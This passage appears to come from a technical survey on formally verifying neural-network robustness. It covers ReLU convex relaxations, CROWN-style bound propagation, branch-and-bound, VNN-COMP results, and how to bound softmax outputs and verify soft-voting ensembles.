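A tighter method keeps the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. Let the input $t$ range over $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$. The graph of the ReLU over this range is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. Three linear inequalities describe it:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

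If a verifier replaces every ReLU with its triangle relaxation, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program. A mixed-integer solver gets the same relaxation when it allows a ReLU's on/off variable to take fractional values.

For the toy network, the top edges of the two triangles are $r\le 0.5(x+1)$ and $s\le 0.75(x+1)$. A small margin needs a small $r$ and a large $s$, so the solver picks $r=\max\{0,x\}$ and $s=0.75(x+1)$. The relaxed margin is then

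$$0.6+\max\{0,x\}-0.75(x+1)=-0.15-0.75x+\max\{0,x\},$$

which is lowest at $x=0$, where it equals $-0.15$. The relaxation allows $s=0.75$ at that point although the true value is 0.5, and the difference of 0.25 is exactly what separates $-0.15$ from the true minimum.

Each triangle depends on the bounds $l$ and $u$ of its ReLU. Computing the best bounds requires solving two more linear programs per neuron, which is impractical for networks with millions of neurons.

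### Backward substitution in CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN and DeepPoly avoid the linear programs by keeping only one line above each ReLU and one line below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is $y=\alpha t$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier starts from the margin and works back towards the input, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines.

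In $m=0.6+r-s$, the coefficient of $r$ is positive, so a lower bound on $m$ needs the lower line of $r$. The coefficient of $s$ is negative, so it needs the upper line of $s$. Substituting both gives

$$m\ \ge\ 0.6+\alpha x-0.75(x+1)\ =\ -0.15+(\alpha-0.75)\,x .$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in $x$, and its smallest value on $[-1,1]$ is $-0.15-|\alpha-0.75|$. A slope of 0 gives $-0.9$, no better than the interval bound. Slopes of 0.5 and 1 both give $-0.4$, and 0.75 gives $-0.15$, which matches the linear program's bound.

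Published methods differ largely in how they choose this slope, and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) groups them by that choice. The earlier methods Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify make the lower line parallel to the upper one, which here means $\alpha=0.5$. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope separately for each ReLU so that the line fits that ReLU closely, and they get better results. But a line that fits one ReLU closely does not necessarily give a good bound on the margin. The input of $r$ ranges over the symmetric interval $[-1,1]$, so every slope leaves the same area between the line and the ReLU. The best slope, 0.75, depends on how $s$ enters the margin.

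A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing at any time and still have a sound result.

The procedure is the same for a deep network. Suppose the verifier has reached $m\ge a^\top y+d$, where $y$ holds the outputs of a ReLU layer. It replaces $y_k$ by its lower line if $a_k\ge 0$ and by its upper line if $a_k<0$, inserts the affine layer that feeds these ReLUs, and collects the coefficients. It repeats this until only the input is left, and has then proved $m\ge A^\top x+d'$ for every $x$ in the box. The smallest value of the right-hand side over the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ is

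$$A^\top x_0+d'-\epsilon\sum_k|A_k| .$$

Each layer's lines depend on the ranges of that layer's inputs, so the verifier first has to run the same procedure for every hidden layer. The number of steps grows with the square of the depth. Almost all of these steps are matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

### Bounding the margin instead of the logits

Backward substitution begins with a row of coefficients. For a margin, it is the row $W_y-W_j$ of the merged last layer described earlier. Any linear property $c^\top z+d$ works the same way. Since $z=Wh+b$,

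$$c^\top z+d=(c^\top W)\,h+(c^\top b+d),$$

so the property becomes one more affine map and merges with the last layer. It adds no approximation error. The verifier can process the rows for all rival classes together as one matrix.

Merging the logits into a margin before bounding can give a tighter bound than bounding each logit separately. Suppose $z_y=3h+1$ and $z_j=2h$ for a hidden value $h$ in $[0,1]$. Separate bounds give $z_y\ge 1$ and $z_j\le 2$, which only proves that the margin $z_y-z_j$ is at least $-1$. The merged margin is $h+1$, which is at least 1. This bound is tighter because both logits depend on $h$, and most of the uncertainty about $h$ cancels in the difference.

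The toy network shows that tighter bounds on each logit are no substitute for merging. The exact ranges of its logits are $[0.6,1.6]$ and $[0,1.5]$. A verifier given only these ranges could prove only that the margin is at least $0.6-1.5=-0.9$. With merging, the triangle relaxation proves a lower bound of $-0.15$, even though it describes each ReLU imprecisely.

If the property is nonlinear in the logits, backward substitution has no row of coefficients to start from. Salman and colleagues handle this case by treating the property as an extra nonlinear layer with a single output. The verifier first bounds that layer by a linear function of the logits, then substitutes backward as usual. Bound propagation therefore still works for a nonlinear property, but it requires an additional approximation at the end of the network that a linear property doesn't need.

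### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had proposed many relaxations of this kind, and Salman and colleagues asked how good the best one could be. They defined the *optimal layer-wise relaxation*, which puts the tightest convex set around each nonlinear layer separately. For a ReLU layer, this set consists of the triangles.

A second group of methods uses the *Lagrangian dual*, in which the solver may violate the network's equations but incurs a penalty for each violation, and then adjusts the penalties to get the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from these methods is the same as that of the optimal layer-wise relaxation, even when researchers apply the dual to the original network without relaxing its activations first. They call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

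The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max pooling with non-overlapping windows. It requires that no two outputs of a layer depend on the same input. A softmax layer violates this condition because each probability depends on all the logits. A nonlinear property with a single output always meets it.

To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron of several ReLU networks, using more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared the result with a greedy bound that takes little computation, a gradient attack, and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which they limited to an hour per problem. The following results are for classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure refers to the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network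 misclassifies somewhere in the box.

| Training method | Radius | Attack (lower bound) | Mixed-integer solver (range) | Best triangle bound (upper) | Greedy bound (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

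The extra computation improved the greedy bound by about ten percentage points on the first two networks. On the network trained with adversarial examples, the mixed-integer solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%, while the best triangle bound proved only that it is at most 61.59%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust inputs that no layer-wise relaxation can certify.

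Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest radius within which an image has no adversarial example. On digit classifiers with the first two kinds of training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which the attack succeeded. This evidence is weaker because it comes from ten images and an attack may miss closer adversarial examples.

The bottom row of the table shows that the barrier matters less when training rewards a network for having tight bounds, because the relaxation then comes close to the true robust error. Salman and colleagues point to work by Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with plain interval bounds and achieved the best verified accuracy of the time, even though those bounds fail on ordinary networks.

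### Joint constraints

The barrier applies to methods that relax each layer separately and describe each ReLU by its own range. In the toy network, the trouble is that the relaxation lets $s$ be too large without making $r$ larger. The two are related, since a ReLU never rises faster than its input. Moving the input from $x$ to $x+0.5$ can therefore raise the output by at most 0.5:

$$s-r\le 0.5 .$$

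Adding this one inequality to the linear program gives $m\ge 0.6-0.5=0.1$, which is the exact answer, with no case splits.

A *cutting plane* is an inequality that removes false solutions without removing any true ones. Useful ones are hard to find in a real network because there are so many possible combinations of neurons. Salman and colleagues describe two early approaches that go past the barrier. Anderson and colleagues relaxed an affine layer together with the ReLU that follows it. Raghunathan and colleagues used *semidefinite programming*, a more general form of convex optimization, which can represent interactions between neurons in the same layer. The semidefinite relaxation is sometimes tighter than the triangle relaxation, but it can be looser when each layer has a single neuron.

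### Branch-and-bound and α,β-CROWN

Splitting is the other way past the barrier. If the verifier divides the toy problem at $x=0$, each half is easy:

- For $x\le 0$, the ReLU $r$ is off, so $r=0$. The input of $s$ now ranges over $[-0.5,0.5]$, and the top edge of its triangle drops to $s\le 0.5(x+1)$. The margin is at least $0.6-0.5(x+1)=0.1-0.5x$, which is never below 0.1.
- For $x\ge 0$, both ReLUs are on. The margin is $0.6+x-(x+0.5)=0.1$ exactly.

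Together, the bounds on the two halves prove that the smallest margin is 0.1. This works only if the verifier recomputes the range of $s$ after the split. With the old line $s\le 0.75(x+1)$, the lower bound on the margin in the left half would still be $-0.15$, at $x=0$.

*Branch-and-bound* repeats this systematically. The verifier computes a lower bound for the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem, either by dividing the input box or by fixing an undecided ReLU as on or off, and bounds each part. It discards every part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest. The search is complete when it splits on ReLUs, for the same reason as in Reluplex.

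This is the case analysis of the exact solvers again, but with a much faster way of closing cases. α,β-CROWN is built around it. In a deep network, a split constrains a hidden value, for instance $t\le 0$ for a ReLU that is off, and the inputs that satisfy this constraint usually don't form a box. The β-CROWN algorithm includes the constraint through a multiplier $\beta\ge 0$. Wherever $t\le 0$,

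$$m\ \ge\ m+\beta t .$$

The verifier bounds the right-hand side over the whole input box by backward substitution and adjusts $\beta$ by gradient ascent to maximize the bound. It can do this for many subproblems at once on a graphics processor and needs no linear programming solver.

According to the developers' account, reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool also includes GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which add cutting planes to the bound propagation. On small networks, it can hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver. In 2025 the developers added the method from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues), which is designed to speed up verification using linear constraints. It removes parts of a subproblem that are already proved safe and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons after a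 split. The developers report that the method cut the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half on some control problems.

The order of the splits also matters. A *lookahead* strategy tries several candidate splits and compares the resulting bounds before choosing one. Davis (2026) added lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and found consistent speedups in both.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on both the function it computes and how the network represents that function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites the networks in existing verification problems so that ReLUs that were fixed over the whole box become undecided. The new networks compute the same outputs, but their properties are harder to prove.

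Even the best tools sometimes run out of time on networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report tests in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries on six such image classifiers. It timed out on about 5% of the queries overall and on 14% of those for the hardest network.

### Activations that are not piecewise linear

Backward substitution also works for networks with smooth activations, because any smooth function on a bounded range lies between two lines. CROWN and DeepPoly already handled sigmoid and tanh. With smooth activations, however, finitely many splits are not guaranteed to make the bounds exact.

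A ReLU becomes exactly linear on each side after one split at 0, whereas splitting a sigmoid's interval shrinks the gap between the curve and its linear bound but never removes it. On $[0,2]$ the sigmoid curves downwards, so the straight line between its endpoints is a valid lower bound, and the largest gap is about 0.041. After a split at 1, each half gets its own line, and the largest gaps are about 0.007 and 0.012. Halving an interval reduces the gap to roughly a quarter.

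GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues that is part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch-and-bound to general nonlinearities in this way. If the true margin is clearly positive, enough splits will prove that it is positive.

The same approach covers functions of several variables. A transformer, for example, multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. If $x\ge l_x$ and $y\ge l_y$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0$, and expanding this gives the linear lower bound

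$$xy\ \ge\ l_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xl_y .$$

A softmax combines exponentials, a sum and a division, so a verifier can bound it step by step with linear functions too.

VNN-COMP has tested verification tools on two vision transformers in its ViT benchmark. These image classifiers use a softmax inside the network to decide how much weight each part of the image gets. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and deliberately kept the networks small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Each pixel may change by up to $1/255$, and a tool has 100 seconds per query. The team removed the queries that plain CROWN-style bounds could easily prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the remaining 200 are fairly difficult.

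The benchmark shows that current verifiers can handle some networks that contain a softmax. It provides less evidence about softmax outputs, because the networks are tiny by the standards of image classification and the property still compares logits, a comparison that can be merged into the last layer without loss.

### What the tools accept

Eight teams submitted tools to VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 benchmarks in the regular track, where each benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 in the extended track. α,β-CROWN won, proving or refuting 2,575 queries in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. The organisers concluded that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on GPUs.

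The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It combines several of the techniques described above, including optimized slopes and branch-and-bound. SuperSimple, which relies on bound propagation alone for its proofs, placed ninth of the 13 tools. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither produces a proof.

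Tools differ widely in the networks they accept. The following table shows what some developers list in their own competition entries.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Supported networks and operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, pooling; transformers |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor; transformers |
| Bright | – | 7 | Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU |
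| nnenum | 6 | 11 | ReLU networks |

PyRAT's entry mentions softmax. α,β-CROWN's entry doesn't, but the tool supports transformers, and its team entered every benchmark in both years, including ViT. Marabou was not ranked in either year, so its capabilities have to be judged from other tests.

The property format has changed more than the tools. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no standard parser, so each tool read the files slightly differently. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and parsers in several programming languages, and it lets a query refer to several networks. Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions, and four extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools handled most of the new files but fell back to version 1.0 when a file used constructs they didn't support. PyRAT's developers say they extended the tool to handle queries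 with several inputs and networks.

In the new version, the softmax still has to be part of the network file, and benchmark designers have long used the same workaround for other functions. The ml4acopf benchmark concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid, and its properties involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express. Its designers added layers to the network that compute how far a prediction violates the physical constraints, so the property file only has to set a simple limit on the output.

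An ensemble that averages probabilities can be encoded the same way. Each member network ends in a softmax, an affine layer averages the results, and the query compares two of the averages. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the members can also stay in separate files, because the comparison is a linear inequality on their combined outputs. A tool that supports softmax can therefore accept the query unchanged. It is less certain that the tool can answer the query, since none of the 2025 benchmark descriptions involves averaged or summed class probabilities.

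## What averaging or summing after the softmax does to the decision

*Post-softmax aggregation* means applying the softmax first and then averaging or summing the probabilities that come out. Designers do this in several situations:

- An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, use the term *soft voting* for averaging the members' probabilities and picking the class with the highest mean. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), on ensembles trained with adversarial examples, uses the same rule.
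- A *stochastic network* has random weights. The system draws several sets of weights, runs the network once with each, and averages the probabilities.
- In *test-time augmentation*, one network classifies several altered copies of an input, such as mirrored or cropped versions of an image, and the system averages the results.
- A *superclass* is a group of classes treated as one answer. A network trained to tell 100 dog breeds apart can answer "dog" by adding up the probabilities of all the breeds.

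One formula covers all of them. Let $p_i^{(t)}(x)$ be the probability that member $t$ assigns to class $i$, where a member can be a network, a set of sampled weights or an altered copy of the input. With $T$ members, a group of classes $A$ gets the probability

$$P_A(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in A}p_i^{(t)}(x).$$

The system picks the group with the largest $P$, so the decision function for $A$ against a rival group $B$ is $P_A-P_B$.

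A system that samples its weights once and keeps them is an ordinary ensemble. If it draws new weights for every input, its answer is random, and anyone claiming robustness has to state whether the claim concerns the expected probabilities or one particular draw. Altered copies of the input are simpler to handle. Mirroring and cropping only move or remove pixels, so they are affine maps that a verifier can merge into the network's first layer.

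Averaging or summing outputs causes difficulty when it comes after a softmax, but averaging alone does not. Fang and Serra mention ensembles as a way to make a learned constraint more reliable. Their networks output a single number without a softmax, so the average is one more affine layer.

### Summing over a superclass

With a single network, all the probabilities have the same denominator, and it cancels when the system compares two groups. $P_A>P_B$ holds exactly when

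$$\log\sum_{i\in A}e^{z_i}-\log\sum_{j\in B}e^{z_j}>0.$$

The decision function is a difference of two log-sum-exps, one for each group. It reduces to the ordinary margin when each group contains a single class, but the exponentials remain if either group is larger.

Suppose three dog breeds have logits of 1 each and "wolf" has a logit of 2. The exponentials total $3e\approx 8.15$ for the dogs and $e^2\approx 7.39$ for the wolf, so summing the breeds' softmax probabilities gives "dog" 0.525 and "wolf" 0.475. Picking the largest logit would give "wolf" instead. Both answers are reasonable, because "wolf" is the most likely single class, but the animal is more likely to be a dog of some breed than a wolf.

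A superclass of $n$ classes can win even if its largest logit is lower than another superclass's, but the gap must be less than $\log n$, because the log-sum-exp of $n$ logits exceeds the largest by at most $\log n$. This limit is about 1.1 for three classes and 4.6 for 100.

No finite set of linear inequalities can reproduce this rule, even when "and" and "or" join them. For example, a group of two classes with logits $a$ and $b$ beats a rival class with logit 0 when $e^a+e^b>1$. As $b$ falls, the value that $a$ must exceed rises towards 0 but never reaches it. It is $-0.145$ at $b=-2$ and $-0.018$ at $b=-4$. Finitely many linear inequalities would give a boundary made of finitely many straight pieces, so the piece that extends towards $b=-\infty$ would be a ray. A ray that gets arbitrarily close to the line $a=0$ as $b$ falls has to lie on that line, but the true boundary never touches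 it.

There are two ways to use superclasses without log-sum-exps. A system can find the class with the largest logit and report the group it belongs to. The group then loses only if some class outside it scores at least as high as every class inside it, which is a combination of linear comparisons. Alternatively, a designer can train the network on the coarse labels, so each superclass has its own logit. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, study a weakness of this approach. A network trained only to separate benign from abnormal lesions can have high overall accuracy and still consistently classify a rare, dangerous type as benign.

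### Averaging over members

With two classes, each member's softmax is a sigmoid of its margin $d_t=z_1^{(t)}-z_2^{(t)}$. The first class wins when its mean probability is above one half, or equivalently when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(d_t)>\frac T2 .$$

Suppose three members have margins of 6, $-2$ and $-2$. The mean margin is 0.67, so an ensemble that averaged logits would choose the first class. The members' probabilities for the first class are 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, which average 0.41, so soft voting chooses the second class.

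The rules give different decisions because the sigmoid flattens out. Raising the first member's margin from 6 to 60 would raise the mean logit by 18, but its probability is already 0.998 and can't exceed 1. However large that margin gets, the three probabilities add up to less than 1.24, which is below the 1.5 required for the first class to win.

Soft voting also differs from *hard voting*, in which each member casts one vote for its preferred class and the majority wins:

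| Member margins | Mean margin | Mean probability of class 1 | Votes for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,\,-2,\,-2$ | $0.67$ (class 1 wins) | $0.41$ (class 2 wins) | 1 of 3 (class 2 wins) |
| $-6,\,0.1,\,0.1$ | $-1.93$ (class 2 wins) | $0.35$ (class 2 wins) | 2 of 3 (class 1 wins) |

In the second example, one member assigns high probability to a wrong class, which outweighs two members that only slightly favor the correct one. A proof about averaged logits or votes therefore does not establish the same result for averaged probabilities.

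The boundary is again curved. If the third member's margin stays at $-2$, the rule selects the first class when $\sigma(d_1)+\sigma(d_2)>1.38$. As $d_2$ grows, the required $d_1$ falls towards about $-0.49$ without reaching it, so the argument about rays also applies to this rule.

With more than two classes, each member also has its own softmax denominator, $S_t=\sum_k e^{z_k^{(t)}}$. The decision function for class $i$ against class $j$ is

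$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{z_i^{(t)}}-e^{z_j^{(t)}}}{S_t}.$$

With several members, the factors $1/S_t$ no longer cancel, and each acts as a weight on its member that changes with the input. Multiplying through by all the denominators removes the fractions but produces products of exponentials from different members. For five members and ten classes, the result has up to 100,000 terms before any cancel.

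Each softmax denominator contains every logit, so a third class's logit can change which of two other classes is ahead. Suppose one member has logits $(2,0,0)$ and another has $(0,\,1.5,\,0)$. The mean probabilities are 0.471, 0.399 and 0.130, and class 1 wins. If the first member's logit for class 3 rises from 0 to 2, the mean probabilities become 0.311, 0.377 and 0.311, and class 2 wins, although neither member's logits for classes 1 and 2 have changed. A verifier that used only the members' margins between classes 1 and 2 would miss this change.

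The flat part of the softmax also makes attacks less reliable. At a margin of 6, the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.0025, a hundredth of its slope at 0, so a confident member contributes very little to the gradient when an attack targets the mean probability. For this reason, *Strength in Numbers* includes attacks that leave out the softmax and use each member's logit for the correct class minus its largest other logit.

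### When the decision stays linear

When a single network compares two ungrouped classes, there is nothing to average or sum, so the comparison is the ordinary margin, even if the network groups other classes together. For example, a system that adds up the probabilities of 100 dog breeds can still compare "cat" with "car" by a linear inequality. Only comparisons that involve "dog" contain a log-sum-exp with more than one term.

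Two members with two classes are also an exception. Since $1-\sigma(d_2)=\sigma(-d_2)$, the condition $\sigma(d_1)+\sigma(d_2)>1$ is the same as $\sigma(d_1)>\sigma(-d_2)$. The sigmoid is increasing, so this is equivalent to

$$d_1+d_2>0 .$$

For such an ensemble, averaging probabilities and averaging logits always give the same answer.

This exception depends on equal weights. If the first member counts for 60% and the second for 40%, a margin above $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ from the first member decides the outcome, whatever the second member outputs. No linear inequality that involves both margins has this property. A third member or a third class also breaks the equivalence, as the earlier examples show.

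### Votes and random choice

Hard voting is not a linear rule, but a mixed-integer solver can represent it exactly. Let the binary variable $v_{t,i}$ be 1 if member $t$ votes for class $i$. For every other class $j$, the constraint

$$z_i^{(t)}\ \ge\ z_j^{(t)}-B\,(1-v_{t,i})$$

allows that vote only if class $i$ has the largest logit, where $B$ is a constant larger than any difference between logits over the box. Each member casts one vote, so $\sum_i v_{t,i}=1$. The total for a class is a sum of binary variables, and comparing two totals is linear. Five members and ten classes need 50 such variables in addition to those for the ReLUs.

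Hard voting creates more cases than averaging, but the number of cases is finite, whereas no finite number of linear cases reproduces an average of softmax outputs. Kovács and colleagues nevertheless consider hard voting more difficult to verify, because the votes can fall in so many ways, while averaging adds only one layer to the joint network.

The researchers trained digit classifiers, combined them into ensembles of five, and measured how accurate soft voting remained when one member had never seen three of the ten digits. For verification they used Marabou, which they report does not support softmax layers, so they removed the softmax and had Marabou sum the members' logits. Their proofs therefore apply to summed logits rather than to the averaged probabilities they tested, and the two rules choose different classes for margins such as 6, $-2$ and $-2$.

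Verifiers can also check whether two members can misclassify the same input in the box, as Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) do in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*. For each member, the query requires that some wrong class score at least as high as the right one. These are linear comparisons joined by "and" and "or", which most verifiers accept. The experiments used 200 images that all the digit networks classified correctly and six radii, which gave 1,200 queries for each pair of networks. In one ensemble of five, the most accurate member also shared the most errors with the others at every radius except the smallest.

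To save time, Amir and colleagues checked only the wrong class with the second-highest score on the original image, so their proofs don't exclude joint errors towards other classes. If a check of every wrong class showed that no two of three members ever err together, it would prove hard voting robust, since at least two votes would always go to the right class. It would not prove soft voting robust, because a single member can be wrong by enough to change which class has the highest mean score.

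A different use of several networks is to answer with one of them and hide which one from the attacker. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, verify systems of this type. The attacker prepares a set of attacks, each of which specifies a change to every image, and picks one at random. The success of such a randomized attack is

$$\min_{c}\ \frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[\ell(c,x,\delta(x))\bigr],$$

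where $c$ ranges over the networks, $X$ is the set of images, and $\ell$ is 1 if network $c$ misclassifies the altered image and 0 otherwise. The system is robust at level $\alpha$ if no attack of the allowed size reaches $\alpha$.

Randomness can help the attacker. Suppose moving an input to the left fools only the first of two networks, and moving it to the right fools only the second. Whichever move the attacker chooses, one network still answers correctly. But if the attacker picks the direction by tossing a coin, each network is wrong half the time.

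Gross and colleagues prove that the attacker never needs more than $(|X|+1)^{|C|}$ different attacks, where $|X|$ is the number of images and $|C|$ is the number of networks. This is because two attacks are interchangeable if they fool each network on the same number of images. For three networks and four images the bound is 125, which is generous. The average counts for the three networks form a point in three-dimensional space, and by Carathéodory's theorem a mixture of four attacks can reach any such point.

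The expected loss multiplies the probability of an attack by the loss $\ell$. Linear constraints can't express a product of two unknown real numbers, but $\ell$ is always 0 or 1. For $a\in[0,1]$ and $b\in\{0,1\}$, the variable $c\in[0,1]$ equals $ab$ exactly when

$$c\ge a-2(1-b),\qquad c\le a+2(1-b),\qquad c\le 2b .$$

The constraints force $c=a$ when $b=1$ and $c=0$ when $b=0$. With softmax probabilities in place of the 0–1 loss, both factors could take any value between 0 and 1, so this encoding would no longer work.

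The problem is NP-hard, and the choice of solver made a large difference. With a limit of 7,200 seconds, the SMT solver Z3 settled 4 of 29 benchmarks, each in 156 to 403 seconds. It found an attack in all four and never proved a system robust. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi settled 27, including eight proofs of robustness, in 0.34 to 739 seconds each. The benchmarks were tiny, with two or three two-class networks and at most four images of no more than 10 by 10 pixels. The results show that the encoding works, but give little indication of how it would perform on full-sized images.

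### Does a nonlinear decision rule out the usual tools?

One could argue that existing verifiers can't handle post-softmax aggregation as follows:

1. Verifiers check linear properties of logits.
2. The decision of an ordinary classifier is a linear property of its logits.
3. The decision after averaging or summing probabilities is not.
4. Therefore verifiers can't be applied to such decisions.

The claim about ordinary classifiers is a theorem, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits. The claim about aggregated decisions is also a theorem, apart from the exceptions above, so neither claim depends on which software is available.

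The argument depends on verification software being able to check only linear properties, but the literature supports only a weaker claim. Amir and colleagues write that users "typically" express queries in linear real arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that most work had dealt with the outputs of piecewise-linear networks before the softmax. Wei and colleagues also list exceptions. In 2020 Bitterwolf and colleagues bounded the highest probability a classifier can assign, to verify detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In 2021 Berrada and colleagues proposed a framework for verifying properties of softmax outputs that also covers stochastic networks.

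Exact solvers restricted to linear arithmetic can't verify an ensemble that averages its members' outputs after the softmax, because they can't represent an exponential. Bound propagation can handle such an ensemble, since a verifier that can bound a softmax inside a transformer can also bound one at the end of each member, and the average adds only an affine layer.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a method that encloses all the outputs a softmax can produce for a given set of inputs. It represents every output as a polynomial in the same variables, so shared uncertainty can cancel when the method subtracts one output from another. This gives sound lower bounds on the differences between probabilities. The paper claims that no sound treatment of softmax for sets of inputs existed before. That can be true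 only in a narrow sense, since Wei and colleagues review linear bounds on the softmax that others had used to verify transformers in 2020 and 2021.

Ensembles are hard to verify even when the decision is linear. A joint network for $k$ members is about $k$ times as large as one member, and the worst-case effort grows exponentially with size. Amir and colleagues avoided verifying whole ensembles for this reason. Kovács and colleagues removed the softmax, but Marabou still ran out of memory on every ensemble of convolutional networks, where the queries contained at least 54,000 ReLUs. A timeout on a soft-voting ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the softmax caused it. A better test would be to verify the same members twice, once with averaged logits and once with averaged probabilities, and compare the running times and the number of inputs proved robust.

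## How tightly the softmax can be bounded

A verifier that keeps the softmax must bound the possible probabilities as the logits vary. How much precision it loses depends on the bounds it uses for the softmax and on the information it has about the logits.

### Constant bounds

Suppose a verifier has computed a range $l_k\le z_k\le u_k$ for each logit. In terms of the differences $v_k=z_k-z_1$, the probability of class 1 is

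$$p_1=\frac1q,\qquad q=1+\sum_{k=2}^{K}e^{v_k}.$$

It falls whenever one of the differences rises. If $a_k\le v_k\le b_k$, then

$$\underline p=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ge2}e^{b_k}}\ \le\ p_1\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ge2}e^{a_k}}=\overline p .$$

Subtracting the logit ranges gives $a_k=l_k-u_1$ and $b_k=u_k-l_1$. These values make the bounds exact for a box of logits, because each bound is attained at a corner of the box. If three logits each range over $[0,1]$, every probability lies between 0.155 and 0.576.

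Bounds that are exact for each probability can still be loose for the difference between two probabilities. In the same example, they give only $p_1-p_2\ge-0.421$, while the true minimum over the box is $-0.364$. The bound is loose because $p_1$ is lowest when $z_3=1$ and $p_2$ is highest when $z_3=0$, so the two extremes cannot occur together.

Wei and colleagues point out that a verifier may have tighter bounds on the differences between logits than it would get by subtracting their separate ranges. In the toy network, bounding each logit separately proves only $p_1\ge0.289$, while applying the triangle relaxation to the merged margin proves $p_1\ge0.463$. The true minimum is 0.525.

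### Lines around the exponential and the reciprocal

Constant bounds on the probabilities don't depend on the logits, so a verifier that substitutes backward has no logit terms to replace with expressions closer to the input. It needs bounds that are linear in the logits. Shi and colleagues (2020) and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) built such bounds to verify transformers, and Wei and colleagues combine the advantages of both.

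On an interval, the exponential curve lies below the chord between its endpoints and above each of its tangents. For a tangent at $t_k$ this means

$$e^{t_k}(v_k-t_k+1)\ \le\ e^{v_k}\ \le\ \frac{b_k-v_k}{b_k-a_k}\,e^{a_k}+\frac{v_k-a_k}{b_k-a_k}\,e^{b_k}.$$

Adding 1 to the sum of the tangents gives a linear lower bound $T(v)$ on $q$, and adding 1 to the sum of the chords gives a linear upper bound $C(v)$. The usual choice of $t_k$ makes the tangent parallel to the chord, which minimizes the area between them, unless that tangent would fall below zero inside the interval.

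The reciprocal is convex too, so a tangent and a chord enclose it in the same way. If $q$ lies between $q_l$ and $q_u$, then for any tangent point $t>0$

$$\frac1t\Bigl(2-\frac qt\Bigr)\ \le\ \frac1q\ \le\ \frac1{q_l}+\frac1{q_u}-\frac{q}{q_l\,q_u}.$$

A larger $q$ means a smaller probability. The lower bound on $p_1$ therefore uses $C(v)$ in place of $q$, and the upper bound uses $T(v)$:

$$L^{\text{lin}}=\frac1t\Bigl(2-\frac{C(v)}t\Bigr),\qquad U^{\text{lin}}=\frac1{q_l}+\frac1{q_u}-\frac{T(v)}{q_l\,q_u}.$$

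Both are linear in the logits, but each contains the error of two approximations.

### Convex bounds

A convex optimization solver can use any lower bound on the softmax that is convex in the logits and any upper bound that is concave, so the bounds don't have to be linear. Wei and colleagues use curved bounds to follow the softmax as closely as possible.

Their *exponential-reciprocal* (ER) bounds follow the same two steps, but they use a straight line only where the curve bends the wrong way:

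$$L^{\text{ER}}=\frac1{C(v)},\qquad U^{\text{ER}}=\overline p+\underline p-\overline p\,\underline p\;q .$$

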